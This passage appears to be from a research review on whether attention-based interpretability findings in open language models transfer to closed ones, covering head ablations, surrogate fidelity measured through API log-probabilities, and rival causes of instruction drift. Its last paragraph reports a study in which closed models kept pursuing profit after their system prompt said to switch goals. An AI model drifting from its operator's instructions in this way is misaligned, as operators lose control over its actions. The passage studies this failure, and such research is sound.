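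Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared a small mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE 1B-7B, with two dense models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. The models had four tasks:

- naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to";
- completing "from the year 1632 to the year 16" with a later year;
- continuing a series such as the days of the week;
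- recalling which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu picked small groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same to random heads in the same layers. The table shows the main result for each combination, in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B (dense) | OLMo 1B (dense) | OLMoE 1B-7B (mixture of experts) |
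|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Previous-token heads: −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name: −32 | Heads attending to the recipient: −18 |
| Later year | Heads attending to the start year: −69 | No group mattered by more than about 1 | Previous-token heads: −6 |
| Series | Heads picked for attending to the latest item: −38 | Heads picked in the same way: −81 | Previous-token heads: −58 |
| Cities | Heads attending to the right city: +37 | Previous-token heads: −32 | Previous-token heads: −38 |

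Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share the same main group of heads with a similar effect. This is overstated, because in the last row OLMo and OLMoE both depend on previous-token heads to a similar degree. The first row is more striking, because all three models rated the recipient above the repeated name in at least 99.6% of sentences, yet each relied most on a different kind of head. A behavioural test would have shown almost no difference between them in this respect.

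The −81 for OLMo is also weaker evidence than it appears. All five heads were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer caused an average drop of 58 points. This also makes Venkatesh's result about first-layer heads harder to interpret.

The experiment also shows that inferring a head's role from its attention is risky, and that a rule for choosing heads can work in one model and fail in another of the same size. In Pythia, removing the heads that attended to the right recipient raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attended to the right city raised it from 49% to 86%. Four of those five heads turned out to be mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sink heads and chose a new group, removing that group lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the filter had found heads that Pythia uses. In OLMo, the same filter excluded the heads that the model needed and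 left a group whose removal did almost nothing.

OLMoE depended mainly on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general build more complex skills on these heads, and proposes Mixtral and DBRX as tests. So far the evidence comes from one such model, trained once. In an earlier experiment, Xu trained a small model six times and found that different heads did the copying each time, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

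### Chat training and size

Users of closed chatbots talk to models with extensive post-training, but many attention studies use base models, which have had none. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested how much this difference matters for one simple effect, repetition priming. They had 15 open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, classify words as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times, with one to 15 other words between repeats. They measured priming as the rise in the log-odds of the right answer from the first appearance to the fourth.

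In all seven base models, the log-odds rose by 5.0 to 6.9, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by at least 150. The eight chat-trained models gained less, and two of them did worse on the repeated word. In base models, priming was stronger for words whose earlier occurrences received more attention, relative to an even spread. In chat-trained models, this correlation was never stronger than 0.12, so attention explained less than 1.5% of the variance in priming.

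They then removed ten heads whose attention best predicted priming:

| Model | Priming, intact | Ten selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3, chat-trained | 2.05 | 1.97 | |
| Qwen2.5, chat-trained | 2.31 | 2.14 | |

In the base models, the selected heads clearly cause much of the effect. The results for the chat-trained models are harder to interpret. If no head's attention predicts priming well, the ten best predictors are close to a random choice, and removing them would do little even if other heads were responsible. The chat-trained models also received each prompt in their chat format, so their inputs differed slightly from those of the base models. The study does show that a link between attention and behaviour in a base model may be absent, or at least undetectable by the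 same method, in the chat version of that model.

Size also made a difference, at least in the chat-trained Qwen2.5 models, the only family tested at several sizes. From 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, attention to earlier occurrences fell steadily, and in the largest models they received less than they would have if attention were spread evenly. Priming fell as well, and at 14 billion parameters it turned into interference. Within each of these models, however, attention and priming were almost unrelated, so their parallel decline in the averages is weak evidence that less attention causes less priming. The trend is also a poor guide to models many times larger.

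Dangal and Shakya's results for function words also varied from model to model, though they compared only base models. Li and colleagues, too, measured attention mainly in a base model. Comparing the base and chat versions of the same model is the obvious check, and it is easy to do because developers often release both.

### Reasons to expect the same mechanism

Some mechanisms recur across models, and the best example is the induction head. When "A B" has appeared in a text and the model reaches "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. Trott points out that these heads meet four of the five criteria. They perform the same function in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths, and work with previous-token heads. Trott's explanation is that copying earlier sequences is an obvious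 way to get better at predicting the next token, which all these models are trained to do.

Successor heads, which map "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "3" to "4", appear in several language models, according to the review of earlier work in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a few heads in the first two layers whose removal damages almost every task. All the Llama models tested had these heads, in similar positions, but only two of the Qwen models did.

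The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) offers a broader argument for transfer. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same statistical picture of the world, even if their designs and training data differ. If so, a large closed model should resemble a large open one more than either resembles a small one. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives a possible reason for this convergence. It studies artificial languages that share high-level grammar but differ in lower-level rules, and explains how the shared structure can lead models trained on different languages to similar representations.

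The evidence for convergence has become more mixed. A common measure called CKA compares the overall arrangement of two models' internal vectors. After correcting for the similarity expected by chance, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found little sign that this arrangement converges as models grow, although agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours survived the correction. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights, so a high score can come from shared architecture alone.

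Even if representations really did converge across models, the models could still use different mechanisms. Xu's three models identified the same recipient but relied on different heads to do so. Transfer from open to closed models is most plausible for basic functions that help any model predict text, such as copying and putting spare attention on a sink. It is less plausible for obeying a system prompt, because models learn this largely in post-training, where developers use different data and methods and the makers of closed models disclose little.

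### How much agreement is worth

Similar models tend to give similar results, so the same result in six open models may count as fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" in six models, all at least 98% accurate. In four Qwen models from two generations, one or two heads seemed to produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, information about the answer was already present several layers before the most important head. The four models with matching results therefore all came from one of the three families tested.

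The contrast between model families is less sharp than Bhardia and colleagues suggest. They scored each head by how much of the right answer it could restore in a prompt with the numbers swapped. The top two heads in Llama scored 0.23 and 0.09, a wider gap than the 0.22 and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, although they report that no head in Llama or Gemma stood out clearly. They also looked for the answer only along the two directions in which the vectors varied most, so they could have missed an earlier signal in the Qwen models. Even so, results from four Qwen models are much weaker evidence about transformers in general than results from four unrelated models would be.

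Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* results each have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent results:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, six models are worth 1.5 independent ones, twenty are worth 1.6, and no number is worth more than 1.7. Nobody knows the correlation for attention experiments, and it surely varies with the question, but there are good reasons to think it's well above zero.

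The close agreement in attention patterns that Chlenski and colleagues found across open models may partly reflect shared design and ancestry. Of the 101 architectures surveyed in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 65 use grouped-query attention or a close variant. Models also descend from one another. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour. Models from the same family ended up close together, and the method can also reveal close but undocumented relationships. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models that generate text in similar ways also tend to fail together.

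Even if five independent models all show an effect, the 95% upper limit on the share of exceptions in the population they come from is 45%, because if only 55% of models showed the effect, five randomly chosen models would all show it 5% of the time. With ten models, the limit is 26%. These figures assume a random sample from a population that includes the target closed model. Trott observes that even the models that exist aren't a representative sample of possible models, since research and commercial interests determine what developers build. The developer of a closed model may not disclose its architecture, size or training data, in which case researchers can't tell whether it belongs to the same population as the models they tested.

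Disagreement among open models is often more informative than agreement. If an effect appears in dense models but not in a mixture-of-experts model, any claim about the effect in a closed model depends on which architecture that model uses, and outsiders may not know.

### A sampling plan

A useful sample varies one thing at a time, so that when a result changes, researchers can tell why. Existing models already allow several such comparisons:

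| What differs | Models to compare |
|---|---|
| Random start | The nine training runs of each small Pythia size |
| Attention design | Pairs from OlmPool that differ in one choice |
| Dense or mixture of experts | OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which are roughly matched in data and design |
| Size | The Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters |
| Chat training | The base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B |

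The Pythia and OlmPool models have no chat training, so they suit tests of retrieval better than tests of obedience.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Anyone who tested sliding windows only in models without grouped-query attention would have measured a loss of about one point instead of nine. The plan therefore needs a few models that combine the features likely to be found in a large current system, such as experts, grouped-query attention, sliding windows and chat training.

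The set of models should also include the largest open model that the researchers can run, even if they can test it on only a fraction of the prompts. Measuring attention need not make this impractical. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, the full table of attention weights has about 500 million entries per head, but only 32,000 of them are from the last token.

In every model, the researchers should choose the heads again by the same procedure, check that the procedure finds heads that matter, and confirm that the behavioural failure occurs. They can't use a model that never disobeys its system prompt to test whether lost attention causes disobedience. They should also fix the list of models, and what would count as a successful repeat, before they see any results, so that they aren't tempted to drop a model as unsuitable because its results don't fit.

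The average is the least useful number to report. Suppose that restoring attention to the instructions raises obedience by 12, 11, 13 and 10 percentage points in four models and lowers it by 2 in a fifth. The average gain is 8.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16, so the effect seems to be real on average. But a claim about a closed model is a claim about one more model, and for that the right range is the prediction interval:

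$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here *x̄* is the average, *s* the standard deviation of the five results (6.1 points), *n* the number of models and *t* a constant that depends on *n* (2.8 for five models). The interval runs from about −10 to 27 points, so even if the closed model were a random draw from the same population as the other five, researchers couldn't be confident that restoring its attention would help.

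When a paper reports all five results, readers can see that the spread comes from a single exception. If that exception is the largest model, or the only mixture-of-experts model, it may well be the one most like the closed model, and the next experiment should test a second model of that kind.

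## Measuring how well an open model stands in for a closed one

An effect found in ten open models may still be absent from the closed model that researchers want to explain. They can reduce this doubt by giving an open and a closed model the same inputs and comparing the responses. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta did this with eleven models in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

### Reading log-odds through an API

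Take a question that a model has to answer with "true" or "false". At the last token of the prompt, the model has a final internal vector, *z*, and every token *a* in its vocabulary has an output vector, *u<sub>a</sub>*. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The log-probability of a token is therefore

$$\log P(a) = z \cdot u_a - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

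The sum in *C* runs over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, while an API returns log-probabilities for about 20 at most. Outsiders can't compute *C*, so they can't recover the score of any single token. But *C* is the same for every token and cancels when they subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z \cdot v$$

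These are the log-odds. Outsiders can't see the vector itself, but the log-odds give them one number for how far it points towards "true" rather than "false".

To find out what the answer depends on, researchers delete one piece of the prompt, *i*, and measure the log-odds again. The change is the attribution of that piece:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i}) = \Delta z_i \cdot v$$

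Here Δ*z<sub>i</sub>* is the change in the final vector. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.08, so the log-odds are ln(0.90/0.08), or 2.42. Without the second sentence of the passage, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.65, and the log-odds are −0.77. The attribution of that sentence is the difference, 3.19, so including it strongly raises the odds of "true".

In practice the second log-probability is sometimes missing. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say they know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that lets users choose which tokens' probabilities they see. When a model assigns almost all the probability to "true", "false" can drop off the list of most likely tokens, which leaves the log-odds undefined. Chlenski and colleagues received the top 19 tokens from each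 model they used through an API, and excluded such cases from their two-answer tests. In a typical pair with GPT-4.1, this removed a quarter of the deletions.

They also tried filling the gaps with an extreme value, which cut the median attribution fidelity between open models and API models from 0.404 to 0.165. They treat the drop as an artefact, because the filled-in values then accounted for 81% of the variance in GPT-4.1's attributions. That seems right, but the main figures therefore leave out many of the cases in which these models are most confident in their answers.

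### Four kinds of fidelity

Each measure is an r², the share of the variation in one list of numbers that a straight line through the other list explains:

- *prediction fidelity* compares the two models' log-odds over all prompts;
- *attribution fidelity* compares their attributions over all deleted pieces;
- *attention fidelity* compares how much attention they give to the same pieces, so both models have to be open;
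- *cross-level fidelity* compares the surrogate's attention to each piece with the target's attributions.

Cross-level fidelity comes closest to what researchers assume when they explain a closed model with an open model's attention.

Two models can make the same predictions even when their attributions differ completely. If a passage has two sentences that both imply "true", one model may rely on the first and the other on the second. Both models would give the same answer with the same confidence, but deleting either sentence would affect only the model that relied on it.

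Two models can have an r² of 1 and still differ in how strongly they respond. For example, r² is 1 if every attribution in the target is exactly three times as large as in the surrogate. In the Meta study, GPT-4.1's log-odds went beyond 30, while those of Llama 3.1-8B stayed below 10. A good surrogate can therefore show which sentences matter to the target without showing how much text it takes to change the target's answer. Squaring also hides the sign, so researchers should check that the correlation is positive.

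### Results for eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues ran five open models themselves: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models through an API. The larger Llama models have public weights, but the team lacked the computing capacity to run them and treated them as closed. Half of the pairs behind the published "open-to-closed" figures therefore have a Llama model as the target.

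The main test was BoolQ, which has 3,270 short passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false". The researchers deleted each sentence in turn, including those in the system prompt and the question, for 27,516 deletions in all. They also deleted 10,000 single words. Three other tests were WinoGrande, where the model picks one of two words to fill a blank; ANLI, where it judges whether a statement follows from a text; and RACE, a set of reading questions with four answer options. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

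| Test | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Attention fidelity (mean attention) | Cross-level fidelity (mean attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.948–0.950 | 0.011–0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

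ANLI and RACE questions have more than two possible answers, so their figures use a generalisation of r² and aren't on the same scale as the others. The cross-level column uses open models as surrogates and all the models as targets. With only the six API models as targets, the BoolQ median was 0.001.

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. On BoolQ, attribution fidelity between an open model and an API model ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. The smallest Qwen model was an outlier, with low prediction fidelity to every other model, but it attended to much the same text as the larger Qwen models. Someone choosing a surrogate by comparing attention patterns could therefore easily have picked it.

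The models' results agreed to some extent about which sentence matters, but far less about which word in it does. The drop from sentences to words was just as large between open models, which give identical results every time, so noise in the API doesn't explain it.

### The noise floor and ceiling

An attribution fidelity of 0.451 is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated models would score and what a model would score against itself. To estimate the score for unrelated models, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among pieces with the same role and position in the prompt, across cases where the correct answer was the same and each model's own answer was also the same. This removes any agreement about what a particular sentence contributes, but the median r² was still 0.175. The remaining agreement came from the question, since deleting it moves both models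 away from their original answers.

The measure is cleaner when restricted to the sentences of the passage. Attribution fidelity was then 0.404 and the shuffled value only 0.017, so almost all of the agreement on these sentences concerns their content.

For the ceiling, they ran every model five more times. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model, the attribution fidelity of a surrogate S and a target T can't exceed

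$$F_{\text{attr}} \le \rho_S \, \rho_T$$

The correlation between runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o's attributions and 0.958 for GPT-4.1's, so noise limits the correlation between the two models to at most 0.913. Every other pair had a higher limit. Correcting all pairs for noise raised the median correlation only from 0.451 to 0.455, so the models really do respond differently.

A closed model can change over time under the same name, and researchers often can't go back to the old version. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeats, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was only 0.925. A fidelity score for a closed model therefore needs to include the date it was measured.

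### Predictions and explanations within one answer

The abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* states that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why. The robustness checks in its appendix give much less support to that contrast. Most of the models are fairly accurate, so their log-odds form two clusters, one for questions whose correct answer is "true" and one for "false". Two models can have high prediction fidelity just by sorting the questions into the same clusters. The clusters don't raise attribution fidelity, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question.

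Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each cluster:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks for "true", disappears for "false" and reverses when both models are right. The last two rows are also biased, since they include only questions on which both models' log-odds have the same sign, but they show that prediction fidelity mostly measures agreement on the answer. The attribution result does not depend on this gap, because even at 0.56, one model's attributions explain only a little over half of the variation in another's.

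Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the model that best matches a target's answers is also likely to be among the best at matching its attributions. Prediction fidelity also takes only one request per prompt to measure, compared with about nine for attribution fidelity.

### What the surrogate's internals add

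The cross-level result of 0.001 is probably so low mainly because attention is a poor guide to influence even within the surrogate, and less because the surrogate differs from its targets. If the surrogate's attention tracked its own attributions perfectly, the r² between that attention and an API model's attributions would equal the attribution fidelity, which had a median of 0.404.

However, that near-zero figure understates the relationship, because attributions can be negative and attention can't. If a model attends strongly to one sentence because it supports "true" and to another because it supports "false", the attributions have opposite signs and the correlation with attention can vanish. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the absolute size of the attributions. An open model's mean attention explained 20% of the variance in another model's attribution sizes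 over all deletions. For passage sentences it explained 14%, or 11% after they allowed for sentence length. Rollout, whose r² with mean or maximum attention was at most 0.054, explained only about 2% for passage sentences. Attention is therefore a weak guide to which sentences matter to another model, and practically no guide to which answer those sentences favour.

Open models allow a closer look at why attributions differ. Since an attribution is a dot product, it splits into factors:

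$$\Delta\ell_i = \|\Delta z_i\| \; \|v\| \; \cos\theta_i$$

The length of Δ*z<sub>i</sub>* is the magnitude of the model's internal response to a deletion, and the cosine measures how closely the direction of that response matches the difference between the two answers. Between open models, the median r² was 0.843 for magnitude and 0.201 for direction. The models seemed similar in how strongly they responded to a deletion, but not in which answer the response favoured.

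Much of the agreement on magnitude comes from the layout of the prompt. Deleting part of the system prompt disturbs every model a lot, and shuffling the magnitudes among pieces with the same role and position still gave an r² of 0.681. On passage sentences, agreement was 0.599 for magnitude (0.046 after shuffling) and 0.137 for direction. The high attention fidelity may have a similar source, because every BoolQ prompt has the same system prompt and order of parts, but the paper doesn't report attention fidelity for passage sentences alone.

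Attribution fidelity was 0.394 for the same open models and sentences, so poor agreement on direction doesn't cap it. This is probably because most sentences barely affect the answer. Their directions are close to random and count as much as any others when directions are compared, but their attributions are too small to affect attribution fidelity much.

The size of a surrogate's attributions predicted the size of another model's attributions much better than attention did. On passage sentences, it explained 42.5% of the variance, or 40% after allowing for sentence length. A researcher with full access to an open model therefore has better tools than attention for finding the text that influences a closed one, such as deleting text from the open model's prompt and checking how its output changes.

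### When a surrogate finds the right sentence

Averages over a whole benchmark hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues studied GPT-4o using Qwen 2.5-14B, its best open surrogate. They ranked the prompts by support, meaning how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. Support requires no data from the closed model, so researchers can compute it before they send that model anything.

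Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time in the top third of prompts by support, and 47% of the time in the rest. In the top third, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, so much of the success can be achieved without a model. The pattern held for the other targets, with 76% and 43% for GPT-4.1 and 83% and 46% for Gemini. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence didn't help, since a model can assign high confidence to an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

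Most of the top third were prompts that Qwen answered "true". When the answer is "true", one sentence in the passage often states it outright, but a "false" answer may follow from what the passage leaves out, which no single deletion can reveal. Even in the top third, Qwen's top sentence matched the target's only 53% to 68% of the time when Qwen answered "false".

The results on wrong answers matter most for explaining failures. When a target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their top sentences matched in 66% to 80% of high-support prompts. When only the target was wrong, they matched in 40% to 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. A surrogate that doesn't fail where the closed model fails is therefore a poor guide to why it failed, even if the two agree closely on other prompts.

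### System prompts and long contexts

Claims about fading attention usually concern instructions, and models differ even more in how they respond to those. In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives for 400 ANLI questions, and compared how the log-odds shifted in each model. The mean r² between models was 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave similar answers, with a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the r² for their shifts was 0.095. With a different set of prompts, each of which was the best for one of the models, it was zero.

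Random variation may explain part of this for the GPT models. Optimised prompts left about 90% of answers unchanged, so many of the shifts were probably small. But random variation can't explain the result for the Qwen models, which give the same output every time and still had a mean r² below 0.1. If two models from the same developer respond so differently to a new system prompt, an open model from another company is doubtful evidence of how a closed model handles its instructions.

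None of these experiments tests attention dilution, because the prompts were short and the researchers deleted text, whereas dilution comes from adding it. They measured attention at the last token and pooled it over all heads and layers, so a few selected heads might have predicted attributions better. The target models were older and answered with a single word, without written reasoning.

The method itself could be adapted to long prompts. Let the log-odds compare the right answer with a wrong one. The loss from adding *n* tokens of other text is then

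$$D_n(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x + n \text{ tokens})$$

Researchers could compute this for many prompts in both models and use the r² in place of attribution fidelity. They could also check whether the fall in the surrogate's attention mass on a prompt predicts the target's loss on the same prompt. That would test the usual inference about dilution far more directly than any result on BoolQ. As in tests on a single model, they would have to keep *n* fixed within each comparison and compare attention with simpler predictors, such as the number of misleading passages.

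Researchers can also measure obedience to a system prompt as log-odds. If the prompt requires answers in French, they can ask a yes-or-no question in English after a long conversation and compare the model's probabilities for "Oui" and "Yes".

### Which closed models return log-probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because they couldn't get log-probabilities, but GPT-5's support for them depends on the version. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that the original GPT-5 models reject requests for log-probabilities, while GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 return some if reasoning is switched off. They also report that requesting two or more alternatives per token often caused a server error. A researcher who has only the chosen token's log-probability must assume that all the remaining probability belongs to the other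 answer.

Forcing the model to choose between two permitted answers can also leave the user without log-probabilities. According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returns an empty list of them when the user imposes a fixed output format, though GPT-4.1 doesn't.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have.

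*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. The previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned them until one day the requests began to fail, according to a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing support was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that it was intended for all the 3.X models.

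| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| Original GPT-5 models | No |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Some, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ruled out when reasoning is on |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes, though one user reports that they stopped |
| Gemini 3 series | No longer |
| Claude | No |

Precise measurements of fidelity are mostly limited to closed models that are no longer the most capable. Researchers should save the raw log-probabilities as they collect them, since a provider can stop offering them in the middle of a study.

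### Estimating log-odds by sampling

Without log-probabilities, researchers can put the same question to the model *k* times and count the answers. If a share *p* of the answers is "true", the estimated log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The standard error of the share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*), and a small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

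$$\text{SE}(\ell) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.25 when *p* is 0.8 and about 1.0 when *p* is 0.99. An attribution is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large if *p* is similar before and after the deletion.

This noise lowers measured fidelity, because it adds variation to the target's attributions that no surrogate can predict. If the target's true attributions have a standard deviation of σ<sub>s</sub> and the sampling error is σ<sub>e</sub>, then

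$$r^2_{\text{measured}} = r^2_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Suppose the true fidelity is 0.45 and the target's attributions have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 samples per prompt and a surrogate whose log-odds are exact, a researcher would on average measure:

| Share of the more common answer | Error of log-odds | Error of attribution | Measured fidelity |
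|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 0.15 |

A good surrogate can therefore look useless if the target usually gives one answer a very high probability. To correct for this, researchers can sample everything twice, find the correlation between the two sets of attributions, and divide the measured fidelity by that correlation. The correction also increases the uncertainty, roughly threefold in the last row.

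The formula fails for very confident answers. When *p* is 0.99, 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no minority answer, which makes the estimate infinite. Adding half an answer to each count avoids this but caps the estimate at ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3. The log-odds of 30 that GPT-4.1 reached correspond to one "false" in about ten trillion answers, so no feasible number of samples could measure them.

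The API's sampling settings can add to the problem by removing unlikely answers. When the top-p setting is 0.98, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.98 and discards the rest. An answer with a probability of 1% would then never appear. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* says that earlier models accepted only 0.98, and suspects that later ones may still apply it silently.

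Dropping the confident prompts can also bias the results. Among the Qwen models, attribution fidelity was 0.11 on the 20% of BoolQ prompts where they were least confident, and 0.54 on the 20% where they were most confident. A study limited to prompts where sampling works well would probably underestimate fidelity on the others.

A reasoning model writes a long text before its final answer, and that text differs from one sample to the next, so the log-odds of the answer no longer come from one internal vector. Researchers can still compare attributions, but they have to let the surrogate reason and sample its answers in the same way as the closed model's.

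Sampling is also expensive. The full BoolQ experiment has about 31,000 distinct inputs, so taking 100 samples of each would require 3.1 million requests. Using only 300 of its prompts would reduce this to about 280,000. The original version of each prompt should get extra samples, because error in its estimate affects every attribution calculated from it.

### A procedure for a new pair of models

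1. Write down the claim and choose prompts that match it, including ones on which the target fails. If the claim is about instructions in long conversations, BoolQ scores for the same pair of models are no substitute.

2. Reduce the behaviour to a choice between two short answers, and check that people would accept this choice as the same behaviour. Add up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "true" and "True".

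3. Record the target's exact version, the date and all settings. Request log-probabilities for both answers, and report how often one is missing. If the API doesn't provide them, run a small trial to see how confident the target is before deciding on the number of samples.

4. Compare several candidate surrogates by prediction fidelity, both overall and within each correct answer. They should have had chat training: Chlenski and colleagues found that the log-odds of base Qwen models stayed near zero on BoolQ whatever the model's size, with little separation between true and false.

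5. Change the input in the way that the claim describes. Researchers can delete sentences to study evidence, reword the system prompt to study instructions, or add text to study dilution. They then compute the attribution fidelity, with a confidence interval that resamples whole prompts, because deletions from the same prompt aren't independent.

6. Estimate the floor by shuffling attributions among pieces with the same role, position and answers, and the ceiling by running the target again.

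7. Compare the surrogate's attention with the target's attributions, both with and without their signs. Do the same with simple predictors such as the length of a sentence and the number of words it shares with the question.

8. Report the prompts on which the target failed separately, and say on how many of them the surrogate failed in the same way.

Chlenski and colleagues set no minimum fidelity for a surrogate, and a sensible minimum depends on the claim. To pick out sentences for further tests on the closed model, a surrogate only has to beat word overlap. To explain a particular failure without such tests, it would need fidelity close to the ceiling when measured on the failures themselves, and no pair in the study has been shown to reach that level.

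## Testing the closed model against rival explanations

Two models can respond alike on most prompts and still fail for different reasons. To explain a closed model's failure, researchers therefore need to test that model's behaviour as well as measure attention in an open-weight model. The test result supports a proposed mechanism only if rival explanations predict a different result.

How strongly a result favours one mechanism over a rival depends on the probability of the result if the mechanism is at work, divided by its probability if the rival is. Suppose obedience has a 90% chance of falling over a long conversation if attention dilution is the cause, and the same chance if the model is copying its own earlier mistakes. The ratio is 1, so a fall is no reason to prefer dilution. Now suppose researchers replace the earlier mistakes with correct replies. If this has an 80% chance of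 restoring obedience when copying is the cause and a 20% chance when dilution is, a recovery favours copying by four to one.

The fall itself is common. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations with 50 turns each, accuracy at following even a single instruction dropped by more than 11% between the first and last turns. Attention dilution could cause this, but so could at least five other things:

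- *Imitation.* The model copies its own earlier replies, including their mistakes, and these fill more and more of the conversation.
- *Meaning.* Something in the added text misleads the model, and the amount of text doesn't matter.
- *Deletion.* Software shortens the conversation before the model receives it, and the rule gets lost.
- *Post-training.* The model has learned habits that the rule goes against.
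- *The serving layer.* Other software around the model, such as a hidden prompt or an output constraint, changes what the model can read or write.

Several of these explanations can apply at once. When a rule loses its influence for any reason, the model often falls back on a habit from post-training.

### Evidence for imitation

The chatbots that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 drifted towards their partner's instructions. Copying from the conversation could explain this at least as well as fading attention. Later studies of closed models tried to separate the two explanations.

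Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt told them to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit for a while first. Most of the models tended to keep pursuing profit after that phase ended, more so when the phase was longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. With that message, this drift was much lower on almost every measure and barely grew with length.

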